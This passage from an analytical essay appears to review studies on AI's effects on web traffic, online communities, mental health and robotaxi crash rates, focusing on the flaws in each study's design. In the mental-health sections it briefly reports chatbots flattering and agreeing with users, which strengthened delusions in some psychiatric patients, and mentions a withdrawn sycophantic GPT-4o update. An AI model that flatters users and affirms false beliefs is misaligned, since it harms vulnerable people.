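Subtracting the changes in levels gives a loss of about 221 views, or 15% of 1,458. This assumes that without overviews, the average English article would have lost 21 views a day, the same number that articles with about a tenth of its readers lost. If English views would instead have fallen by the same percentage as the others, they would have dropped to about 1,261 without overviews, and overviews would have reduced them by a further 3.5%.

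Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan reported a 3.5% loss in April too, as a robustness check, along with 8.1% from a model using weighted logarithms. They preferred levels partly because advertising income depends on the number of visits. That is a good reason to express the answer in visits, but it doesn't mean that large and small pages were likely to lose the same number.

The selection of articles made this problem worse. An article entered the April sample if it had been among the 1,000 most viewed in one of the five languages on at least one day between July 2023 and 21 March 2024. Articles chosen because they were once very popular tend to lose readers afterwards, with or without AI. English articles start with more readers, so an ordinary loss of interest, measured in absolute numbers of views, can look like an effect of overviews.

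English articles may already have been losing about half a view per day relative to the others before the test began (p = 0.068). The April paper treats this as no evidence of a meaningful divergence. But the midpoints of its two periods are 146 days apart, so if the trend had continued, it would account for about 73 of the 221 lost views.

The estimate in the October version still depends on the comparison language. With Japanese, the estimated loss is 16.5%, using data that stop in July 2024, just before Google launched overviews in Japan. Because the estimate triples with a different language and period, it probably reflects other things that were happening to these editions. The German and French results are a better guide than the old 15%, but the design isn't precise enough to justify reporting them to two decimal places.

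Language is also an imprecise stand-in for country, because only about 40% of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States. If overviews affected only American readers, a 5.45% loss across all readers would mean a loss of about 14% among Americans (5.45 ÷ 0.4), and a 4.82% loss would mean about 12%.

These figures are rough. British and Indian readers got overviews in August 2024, so the exposed share is larger in later data. If that share were 60%, the loss per exposed reader would be about 9%. The American share of visits from search may also differ from 40%, and some people in the United States read the German and French editions. Dividing by 0.4 also multiplies any error in the original estimate by 2.5. The Japanese comparison would imply that Wikipedia lost 41% of its American search visits, which is hard to believe for a feature that appeared on only a minority of searches.

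### Hiding the overviews at random

Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran an experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, so they did not need a stand-in. They began recruiting American desktop users of Chrome in January 2026, and 1,065 joined the main study and installed an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. The extension removed every overview for 374 randomly chosen participants and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the rest were sent to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

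| | With overviews | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search, where Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share of these searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks to outside websites per search, where Google produced no overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

These are clicks on organic links, which exclude advertisements. The first row implies that an overview cuts them by 38%. A revision in June 2026 put the figure at 39.8%, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The last row is a placebo test, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The small difference there is not statistically significant. Even if the group without overviews would have made 0.03 more clicks per search anyway, the effect would still be about 34%. Both groups searched equally often, so fewer clicks per search meant fewer visits overall.

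Links inside the overviews did little to make up for the loss. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that these links produced about 8% of all clicks. They also found that people who clicked through stayed on the website about as long in both groups, which is evidence against Google's claim that overviews send websites better visitors.

Participants without overviews rated their searches as highly as the others did. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews divert traffic without measurably improving users' experience. The survey results support this, but over 95% of participants did not notice a change or were unsure. A general question about two weeks of searching could also easily fail to detect a few seconds saved on each search.

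The loss came almost entirely from searches with the overview at the top of the page, where it cut clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. Overviews lower on the page made no difference to clicks. However, Google chooses the position and may put overviews lower for searches in which people would have clicked anyway, so moving overviews down might not restore the traffic.

The 38% applies only to searches with an overview, which were about 42% of the total. Per 1,000 searches, overviews reduce clicks on the 420 affected searches from about 256 to 160. The other 580 produce about 365 clicks either way, so total clicks fall from about 621 to 525, or by 16%. This is close to the 12–14% loss calculated for Wikipedia's American readers, though partly by coincidence. The audits that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite found overviews on only about 18% of searches, and at that rate total clicks would fall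 by about 7%. Wikipedia may have lost more than the average website because it answers factual questions that a summary can settle.

The experiment gives the best evidence on how an overview affects a search. But it changed the results page for only a few hundred people while the rest of the web stayed the same, so it can't measure how publishers respond when they lose readers. It also covered only desktop computers.

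### Reddit and the adult communities

*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) suggests that Google's AI overviews increased commenting on Reddit, a site made up of discussion communities called subreddits. Google's policies bar overviews from citing adult material, although adult communities still appear in ordinary search results. Zhang and colleagues compared 70,683 general communities with 34,329 adult ones from January 2024 to July 2025, using the international launch of overviews on 15 August 2024 as the start of the treatment. General communities gained 12.6 comments a day relative to adult ones, an increase of 12.0%, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%.

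This can be attributed to overviews only if adult communities are a fair comparison. Adult and general communities both run on Reddit's software and are affected by its outages. The study cites earlier research in which about 98% of people who posted in adult communities did not appear in general ones. This small overlap limits spillovers, but it also means that the comparison group consists of different people with different interests.

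| Comments per community per day | Before | After | Change | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General communities | 105.4 | 114.5 | +9.2 | +8.7% |
| Adult communities | 32.3 | 28.8 | −3.4 | −10.7% |

About a quarter of the 12.6-comment gain comes from the decline in the adult communities. If something specific to those communities caused the decline, the gain is at most 9.2 comments and cannot be separated from the effects of other changes on Reddit. On a percentage scale, the estimate would be about 22%, and more than half of it would come from the decline. Using absolute numbers instead of percentages makes the effect look smaller here, whereas it made the effect look larger in the Wikipedia study.

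One possible cause of the decline is American state laws that require adult websites to check visitors' ages. Zhang and colleagues argue that these laws do not apply to Reddit, because they cover sites where roughly a third or more of the content is sexual, and adult posts make up only about 5% of Reddit's. They add that people shut out of pornography sites may have moved to Reddit, which would have raised adult activity. This is a good response, but the American presidential election of November 2024 is harder to rule out as a cause because it fell within the treatment period. Political news gives people much more to discuss in general communities than in adult ones, and comments in general communities peaked in February 2025, soon after the new president took office. Leaving out that month lowers the estimate only to 11.2%, but the election may have affected other months too.

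General communities gained on adult ones between May and July 2024, so the groups were not moving in parallel just before August either. Zhang and colleagues interpret this gain as an early effect of the American launch, and moving the treatment date to May still gives an increase of 10.1%. The breakdown values are also low, at 0.30 for comments and 0.50 for commenters. If overviews caused the gain before August, these values understate how robust the result is, but the result then depends on that explanation being correct. Adult communities are therefore a usable comparison, but not a very strong one.

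The study suggests that Reddit gained because summaries can replace facts but not discussions. A summary can name the capital of France, but someone who asks what living in Paris is like may still want to read what residents say. A language model classified the communities as fact-based or experience-based. The experience-based communities gained 17.6 comments a day, and the fact-based ones gained 7.7. These are absolute numbers, not percentages, so the gap could partly reflect larger experience-based communities. The study's explanation also doesn't account for the gain in fact-based communities.

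AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions, became available worldwide on 21 August 2025. In data extended to December, experience-based communities' extra gain over fact-based ones fell from 9.5 comments a day to −0.2, and their total gain fell from 17.2 comments to 4.6. By November, the gain across all general communities was no longer distinguishable from zero.

The timing fits the idea that a conversation with AI can replace some human discussion. However, the gain held steady until the end of July, even though some Americans had AI Mode from May 2025. Other influences on experience-based discussion that autumn could also have contributed. In the experiment, people sent to AI Mode clicked on outside websites even less than those who saw overviews, but many of them dropped out or bypassed AI Mode, so those who remained may not be typical.

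### How all three results can hold

One study measures clicks from Google, another measures page views from any source, and the third measures comments, which require someone to take part. Many people who read Reddit never comment, so comments there could rise even while visits from search fell.

Reddit's visits could also rise while total visits to websites fall. Suppose overviews reduce total clicks from 621 to 525 per 1,000 searches, as in the calculation above, but raise Reddit's share from 5% to 7% because they often cite it. Reddit's clicks then rise from 31 to 37, while all other websites together lose about 100. The shares are invented, but they illustrate why a loss for the average website is weak evidence of a loss for a particular one.

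| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, October 2026 | The same articles in German and French | Wikipedia's visits from search | −5.45% and −4.82% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Randomly hidden overviews | Clicks to outside websites, on searches with an overview | −38% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Adult communities | Reddit comments | +12.0% |

The results are also averages over different groups. The experiment's result covers only searches in which an overview appeared. The Wikipedia estimate also includes searches without an overview and readers in countries that did not have the feature, so it would be much smaller than 38% even if overviews had the same effect on Wikipedia as on other websites.

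### Earlier evidence from Stack Overflow

The first studies were about chatbots. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) found that questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. They used Russian and Chinese sites as comparisons because access to ChatGPT was limited there, and mathematics forums because ChatGPT was worse at mathematics at the time. Mathematics forums would probably be a poor comparison today because chatbots have improved at the subject. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also found a decline on Stack Overflow but none of comparable size on Reddit, and attributed the difference to Reddit's stronger social ties.

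These results are for chatbots that answered from their training data and mostly gave no links. Later studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, cover people's browsing as a whole. Padilla and colleagues (2025) found that people who adopted language models made roughly 20% fewer searches, and that small websites accounted for most of the drop in browsing. Gholami and colleagues (2026) found that adopters visited more distinct websites. Both findings can be true if people make fewer visits but spread them across more websites. People in both studies chose whether to adopt language models, whereas participants in the experiment with hidden overviews did not choose their condition.

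### Publishers that block AI crawlers

News publishers can ask AI companies not to collect their pages with crawlers, the programs that gather web pages automatically. Publishers began blocking crawlers at different times, so researchers can compare those that had blocked them with those that had not yet. Zhao and Berman made this comparison using a difference-in-differences design and found that blocking was associated with lower traffic at large publishers.

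Traffic may fall after a publisher blocks AI crawlers because chatbots and AI search engines stop sending readers to a site they can no longer cite. It may also fall because some traffic data include visits by the crawlers themselves, so a successful block lowers the total even if the publisher loses no readers. Estimates based on human visits avoid this second problem, but they can still be biased because publishers choose when to block. A publisher already losing readers to chatbots has more reason to block crawlers, and its traffic would probably have kept falling anyway. Estimators designed for staggered adoption don't remove this bias.

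Even a sound estimate would apply only to one publisher acting alone. If one newspaper blocks the crawlers, a chatbot can cite its rivals, but if all newspapers block them, the chatbot has no close substitute to cite, and the effect on each newspaper could be very different.

### Petitions on Change.org

AI can also change how people take part in public life. The petition website Change.org introduced an AI writing tool that reached users in Australia eleven weeks later than users elsewhere. Researchers used the Australian users as a comparison group for those weeks and preregistered their analysis. Access to the tool changed the petitions people wrote but did not make them more successful.

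As with Italy's ban, the result holds only if nothing else changed in that country during those weeks. Australians could already use ChatGPT to write a petition, so the estimate is only the effect of having a tool built into the website.

The lack of success has at least two possible explanations. Better writing may matter little compared with the cause itself or how widely supporters share the petition. Petitions may also compete for a limited number of signatures, like the applicants competing for 20 jobs, so improving all of them would leave the average unchanged. Under either explanation, the tool could still affect public debate, because a website full of similar petitions could change how seriously politicians take them.

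### AI fakes, trust and elections

One of the few field experiments on misinformation took place at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large German newspaper. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) showed randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. These readers became more worried about misinformation and trusted the news less, including the newspaper. Yet they visited its website 2.5% more per day immediately afterwards, and after five months 1.1% more of them had kept their subscriptions. The researchers suggest that a reliable source becomes more valuable when people think fakes are common, even if they trust everything a little less.

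The experiment varied readers' awareness of AI fakes, while the supply of fakes stayed the same for everyone. It therefore didn't measure how many people believe a fake they come across, or what happens when fakes become more common. Its participants also already subscribed to a serious newspaper. People who get their news from social media have no such subscription, and might respond to the same warning by believing nothing.

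Evidence on beliefs and elections is thinner still. In a 2025 review by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, only 9 of 86 papers claimed to measure impact. Counting fakes is a poor substitute for measuring their impact, for the same reason that counting users is. A fake video may get a million views from people who had already decided how to vote, or who watched it because a newspaper had exposed it as fake.

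Elections are also hard to study with the methods used on websites. A national election happens on one day, and a fake aimed at one region can reach every other region within hours, so there may be no unexposed voters to compare. The people who see the most political fakes are often those who follow politics most closely, and they differ from other voters in ways that also affect how they vote. Platforms could randomly vary how prominently they label or recommend AI-generated political content and then survey users about what they believe. This would measure an effect on beliefs, but most surveys could not detect a shift of half a percentage point in votes, which can decide a close election.

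## Measuring effects on users' mental health

People often turn to a chatbot because they are lonely or depressed, so users can be in worse mental health than non-users even if the chatbot has no effect or helps. Many surveys measure depression with the PHQ-9, a nine-symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, where 10 or more indicates at least moderate depression. Suppose people who take up a chatbot would have scored 9 on average without it, while everyone else averages 6. If the chatbot lowers its users' scores by 1 point, users will average 8, and the chatbot will look harmful when they are compared with non-users, even though it helped.

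This kind of self-selection is probably common. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health, though some of the surveys covered only people who already used chatbots. The University of Michigan Depression Center cites data from the research organisation RAND showing that 22% of Americans aged 18–21 ask AI for mental health advice. Psychosis often begins at that age, so some young people will, by coincidence, become ill soon after they start using a chatbot.

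### Two papers by one team

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, January 2026) reports on a survey of 20,847 people from spring 2025. After adjustment for age, income, education and other demographic differences, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher on the PHQ-9 than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher than never-users. Daily users' odds of at least moderate depression were about 30% higher.

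Personal use was associated with higher scores, but use for work or school was not. This could reflect self-selection, because an unhappy person can choose to open a chatbot at night, whereas people often use one at work because their job requires it. It could also reflect harm, since one would expect emotional harm to arise in personal conversations. The paper describes its results as "equally consistent" with depression leading to AI use.

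In May, the same team published *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), which followed people over time and found no association between AI use and later depressive symptoms. It used target trial emulation, in which researchers write down the randomised trial they would run if they could, then imitate each part of it with existing data.

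| Part of the trial | Ideal experiment | May paper |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Recruit adults | Adults who answered the first survey |
| Treatment groups | Frequent AI use, or less | People who reported using AI several times a week or more, and everyone else |
| Start of follow-up | Day of assignment | The survey in which people reported their AI use |
| Assignment | Coin toss | Statistical adjustment for recorded differences |
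| Outcome | PHQ-9 score some months later | PHQ-9 score in a later survey |

Fixing the start of follow-up ensures that AI use is measured before the outcome. Suppose someone becomes depressed in September and starts using AI every day in October. A single survey in November would count them as a depressed AI user. In an emulated trial that starts in June, they would be in the group with little AI use.

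When AI use isn't randomly assigned, researchers adjust for differences between frequent users and others, often by weighting. Suppose 40 of 100 people with a history of depression use AI often, but only 10 of 100 people without one do. At follow-up, people with a history of depression score 12 on average and people without one score 4, whether or not they use AI. Frequent users then average 10.4 and the others 7.2, although AI has no effect. Weighting counts each frequent user with a history of depression 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 times and each one without it 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 times. Their average becomes 8, and the same procedure gives 8 for the others. This removes the false effect, but it requires a survey that asked about past depression.

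In the May paper, frequent users scored 0.18 points lower at follow-up than the others, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.94 to +0.59. The interval excludes increases as large as those in the January paper, but the papers aren't exactly comparable because the May paper used a lower threshold for frequent use and its data end in January 2025. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes the team's conclusion that the earlier association may have come from confounding.

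That explanation is more likely, but the emulation has two weaknesses that adjustment may not fix. First, only 3,109 of the 19,099 participants (16.3%) returned for follow-up. If AI made some people severely depressed and they stopped answering surveys, the harm would be missing from the data. Second, many frequent users had presumably been using AI before the first survey. If it had raised their scores in 2023 and kept them there, a comparison of later changes would miss the effect. A real trial could avoid this second problem by recruiting people who had never used AI, but they are increasingly rare.

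### Giving up AI for two weeks

Researchers can instead pay users to stop using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

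Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the fourteen-day group relative to the one-day group (p = 0.03). A change of this size would move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The fourteen-day group also reported seeing more people in person, and some participants described asking family or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. Mood and broader wellbeing did not change significantly.

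Two weeks after the fourteen-day group could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a further survey. The fourteen-day group may have kept the habit of asking other people. They also said they were still using AI less, but data from participants who shared their usage showed no significant difference.

The main result is statistically fragile. Zhao and colleagues preregistered separate predictions for loneliness and mood but did not correct for testing both. Splitting the 5% threshold between the two tests would require a p-value below 0.025, and the main result's unrounded p-value is 0.028.

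Dropout seems unlikely to explain the whole effect. By the end of the fourteen days, 14% of the fourteen-day group had left, compared with 26% of the one-day group, which had less money at stake (a bonus of $5.71 instead of $80). For the extra dropouts to explain the whole effect, their loneliness would have had to fall by about 0.7 standard deviations more than that of the people who stayed in the one-day group. A smaller difference could still make the result non-significant.

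Bias from self-reporting is harder to dismiss. Participants knew how long they had given up AI, and anyone who believes that chatbots isolate people might report feeling less lonely after two weeks without one. The comparison group gave up AI for one day to make its experience more similar, but one day gives people much less reason to expect a change.

The volunteers also had to be willing to stop for $40 a week. People who depend on a chatbot for company would probably refuse, and they are the users who raise the most concern. Only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected were about relationships or personal reflection, so the experiment is mainly about ordinary assistants.

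As with the ChatGPT outages, removing a tool may not reverse the effects of introducing it. A colleague may be happy to answer extra questions for two weeks but not for two years, and someone who starts using ChatGPT may lose the habit of asking colleagues only gradually. Loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, which is consistent with a gradual loss of contact, but early adopters may also differ from later ones in other ways. The experiment also removed AI from individuals whose friends still had it. If a whole office gave it up, colleagues would start asking one another for help, and the effect could be larger.

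### Companion users on Reddit

AI companions, such as the popular Replika, are chatbots that act as a friend or partner. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang et al., 2025) studied 1,984 Reddit users who had written about "my Replika". The study used earlier posts to estimate each person's probability of belonging to this group (their propensity score), then compared the group with people who had similar scores in three other groups. Those groups came from forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, forums about voice assistants, and forums unrelated to AI.

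The team then used difference-in-differences to compare the year before each person's first post in a Replika forum with the year after it. Software that classifies language detected more signs of loneliness, depression, stress and suicidal thoughts in Replika users' posts, relative to all three groups. In the matched comparison, signs of suicidal thoughts were 28% to 52% more common.

The date of someone's first forum post is a poor proxy for when they started using Replika. Some people had probably used the app for months before posting, so the "before" period includes part of the treatment. Others may have started posting because something had gone wrong, such as Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023, a month into the period from which the team drew its users. Matching on a year of posts also misses sudden changes in someone's life. One interviewee had lost a partner and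 created a chatbot character that resembled her. Bereavement could explain both the use of a companion chatbot and the distress, and a comparison group that had not been bereaved would not reveal this.

The longitudinal study *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companion use to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. This agrees with the deactivation experiment, but the causation could also run the other way, because people who are losing touch with friends have more reason to talk to a companion.

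### When a companion is taken away

Companies sometimes change or withdraw an AI companion for reasons unrelated to any one user's mental health, which creates a natural experiment. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19 such events using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. It used an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before an event and measures how far the outcome jumps away from it. The study estimated the trend from the 90 days before each event, adjusted for changes in three other forums, and followed outcomes for two weeks afterwards.

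After an average event, the odds that a post showed signs of anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it showed signs of suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%, though the 95% interval for the second estimate narrowly includes zero. If 2% of posts showed signs of suicidal thoughts before the event, an 11.5% increase in the odds would bring the share to about 2.2%. Signs of stress rose by 6% and then began to fade. The increase in suicidal language was larger when the event removed something that sustained the relationship, as when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025.

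These figures probably overstate the effect of a typical change, because when a change left the companion available, the study included it only if users had visibly objected. The mix of people posting may also have changed. If only upset users post more, the share of distressed posts rises even if nobody's mental health gets worse. The classifiers could misclassify grief over a chatbot that "died" as suicidal thoughts.

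Even a perfect estimate would measure only the effect of withdrawal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which users who saw their chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to express poor mental health after such changes. Their distress could have arisen because the companion had been helping them or because it had made them dependent. It also doesn't contradict the fall in loneliness in the deactivation experiment, where people voluntarily gave up a different kind of product for pay and knew they would get it back.

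Age limits could provide a better comparison. According to Fortune (2025), the companion platform Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits, that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Researchers could compare the mental health of 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds. Because many people leave school or home at about 18, they should measure how much the gap between the two ages changed after the rule. The comparison should start before the announcement, because the company limited under-18s to two hours a day until the ban took effect.

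However, *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that users can easily get around the age cut-off by signing up with a false age. An estimate of the rule's effect on teenagers who lost access would leave out those who lied to keep it, and they may be the most attached. The effect could also be positive or negative, since one teenager in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) described losing an app that had helped with their mental health.

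### Psychiatric records in Denmark

Severe harm is more likely to appear in medical records than in a survey of the general public. Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group at Aarhus University searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", and published the results in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 patients, most often by worsening delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. Østergaard's explanation is that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which can strengthen a false belief.

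Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives about one patient in 1,400, but this is not a rate of harm. The 54,000 include people who never used a chatbot, and the 38 include only cases that staff noticed and wrote down. The true number of patients harmed could be much higher, or it could be lower because some of the 38 might have deteriorated anyway. The number of such notes rose over time, but Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff.

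Searching for cases can reveal what kinds of harm to look for and which patients doctors should ask about chatbots. But like an incident count, it lacks a counterfactual, and the university states that the study does not document a direct causal relationship. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, nevertheless classifies the study as evidence of "realized harm". The records also describe patients who used chatbots in ways that may have helped, for example to understand their symptoms.

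Individual case reports have the same limitation. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause.

### Severe harm behind an average near zero

If a chatbot raises the PHQ-9 score of one user in 1,000 by 10 points and doesn't affect anyone else, the average rises by 0.01 points. No survey of a few thousand people could detect that. The May paper's interval has an upper limit of 0.59 points, so its results are consistent with about 6% of frequent users getting worse by 10 points if the rest were unaffected.

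The May paper also used causal forests, a machine-learning method that searches for groups in which the effect differs, and found no significant variation. But if frequent users returned at the same rate as everyone else, the follow-up included only about 470 of them. A harm that affects one user in 1,000 would probably have affected none of them. The deactivation experiment was also too small to detect such a harm.

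To find rare harms, researchers can start from people who became ill. A case-crossover study compares each patient's chatbot use just before a hospital admission with their use at an earlier time. Suppose that of 100 patients admitted with psychosis, 18 used a chatbot heavily in the fortnight before admission but not in a fortnight three months earlier, and 6 did the reverse. The ratio of 18 to 6 suggests that heavy use triples the odds of admission. Genes, childhood and other lasting differences between people can't explain the ratio, because the study compares each patient only with themselves.

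The period studied just before admission has to be long enough to cover a gradual decline, because *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who seem to drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. But early psychosis can also keep someone awake and talking to a chatbot all night, so the illness may cause the heavy use.

A change made by the company would help to separate the two. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering and withdrew it within days. If agreement strengthens delusions, psychiatric admissions should have risen among ChatGPT users soon afterwards, relative to users of other chatbots. Testing this would require linking usage logs to hospital records for a very large number of people, and studying suicide would require even more people because it is rarer. A few days of exposure might also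 be too short to have a measurable effect. A change that lasted for months and reached users on different dates would be a stronger test.

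## Measuring effects on accidents and security incidents

Most of the severe harm from chatbots leaves no public record. Crashes of driverless taxis are much better documented, because American companies have to report them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. One company, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars drive. Its taxis are therefore the best case for working out what an incident count leaves out, so this section starts with them and then covers AI agents and cyberattacks, where much more is missing.

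### Why a count of incidents is not an effect

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 254 Waymo crashes in San Francisco, 186 in Los Angeles, 134 in Phoenix and 74 in Austin from June 2025 to April 2026. Austin had the fewest crashes but, based on the paper's estimates of miles driven, the highest rate, at 10.2 per million miles compared with 2.9 in Phoenix.

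The mileage used to calculate a rate must also be accurate. The paper divided Waymo's miles between cities according to each city's share of all miles up to the end of 2025, which understates the miles in a city where the service is new and growing fast. It estimated 7.3 million miles for Austin over eleven months. But Waymo's running total for Austin then grew by about 10 million miles in half a year, from 10.7 million at the end of 2025 to 21.1 million in June 2026. If the true figure for the eleven months was 12 million, Austin's rate was about 6.

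Crash counts also change when reporting rules change. Until June 2025, NHTSA required reports of almost any physical contact, so a car that scraped its underside entering a car park could count as a crash. NHTSA then introduced minimum damage thresholds, which should reduce the number of reports even if the cars drive as before. Even with a complete count and the right mileage, researchers still need a counterfactual, which here is the number of crashes human drivers would have had on the same trips.

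### Fifty million driverless miles

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars drove 50 million miles without a human driver, while people drove 222 billion miles in the same four urban areas. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes (95% interval 60% to 75%) and 81% fewer injury crashes (68% to 89%) than the human drivers.

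The main difficulty was unequal reporting. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that people fail to report around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries, while driverless-car companies report even scratches. Teoh and colleagues removed duplicate reports and kept only crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They then read the description of each remaining crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted every "maybe" against the driverless cars.

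The result depends heavily on this step. The first and last rows of the table apply the study's counts to different rules.

| Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers (4.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | +83% |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | −68% |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | −88% |

Without the correction, Waymo would appear to crash nearly twice as often as people do. The researchers' judgements about which crashes were worth reporting are subjective, but Waymo would match the human rate only if 203 of the 372 crashes were worth reporting, more than three times as many as the researchers counted.

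| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

Waymo drove too few miles in Austin to show whether the city is a real exception. It had two crashes there, and human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 over the same distance. The data are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

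The small gap in San Francisco probably has more to do with police records than with driving. More than half of the human crashes recorded there involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor crashes are missing from the San Francisco data. Arizona also has a lower damage threshold for reporting crashes. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate.

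Waymo's cars did not use freeways in those years, so Teoh and colleagues left freeways out of both the human crashes and the human miles. They could not match the remaining roads as closely. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, and there are no data on how many miles people drive on such roads. The mix of cities matters less, since weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove gives a reduction of 67%.

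A small part of the fall in injuries is due to some Waymo cars being empty when they crashed. Nobody was in the car in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes. If those crashes had injured people as often as crashes of occupied cars did, the fall would be about 74% instead of 81%.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a comparison that now covers 271 million miles, up to June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. It raises the human rate of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people don't report, instead of discarding its own minor crashes. It also weights that rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

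These choices greatly affect the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study's is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of only about 1.5. Geography probably explains much of the rest, because the IIHS figure covers Oakland and the suburbs, whereas Waymo's gives most weight to busy city streets. Waymo's approach is closer to the right counterfactual here, since its taxis drive on those streets.

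The overall result doesn't depend on the most debatable adjustment, the correction for unreported crashes, even though a company has an interest in a benchmark that makes its cars look safer. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Crashes in which an airbag inflates are also 82% less frequent, with no such correction, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. Both comparisons rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. Its former rival Cruise had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to count in the IIHS study, but nobody outside Cruise can calculate a crash rate from them, because companies have to report crashes but not miles.

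### Three crashes in New York

The average driver may be the wrong comparison for a robotaxi. In July 2026, a research programme at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans argued that robotaxis would mostly replace professional drivers, who they said were much safer. Their report, *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, originally found that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire vehicles.

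The comparison group was sensible, but Waymo's rate was based on three crashes. According to an opinion article in City Journal, these occurred over 220 million miles nationwide, while the for-hire fleet had 16 crashes in 1.75 billion miles. If both fleets were equally safe, Waymo would have three or more of the 19 crashes by chance about 36% of the time.

In one of the three crashes, a human driver hit a line of stopped cars at 98 mph, and one of those cars bumped an empty Waymo (Miller, 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*). Without that crash, the two rates would be the same. It would be unfair to drop it without also dropping the for-hire crashes that other drivers caused, but a difference that depends on one crash is weak evidence.

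The definitions did not match either. For the for-hire fleet, the report used a category limited to injuries that threaten life or are likely to cause lasting disability. Of the 16 crashes it counted, 15 were fatal, which would mean that taxi drivers almost never injured anyone seriously without killing someone. Across all New York traffic, the report counted about 13 serious crashes for each fatal one. City Journal applies that ratio to the for-hire fleet and gets about 190 serious crashes, which would make Waymo's rate roughly an eighth of the fleet's. That figure is a guess, but it shows how much the missing injuries affect the comparison.

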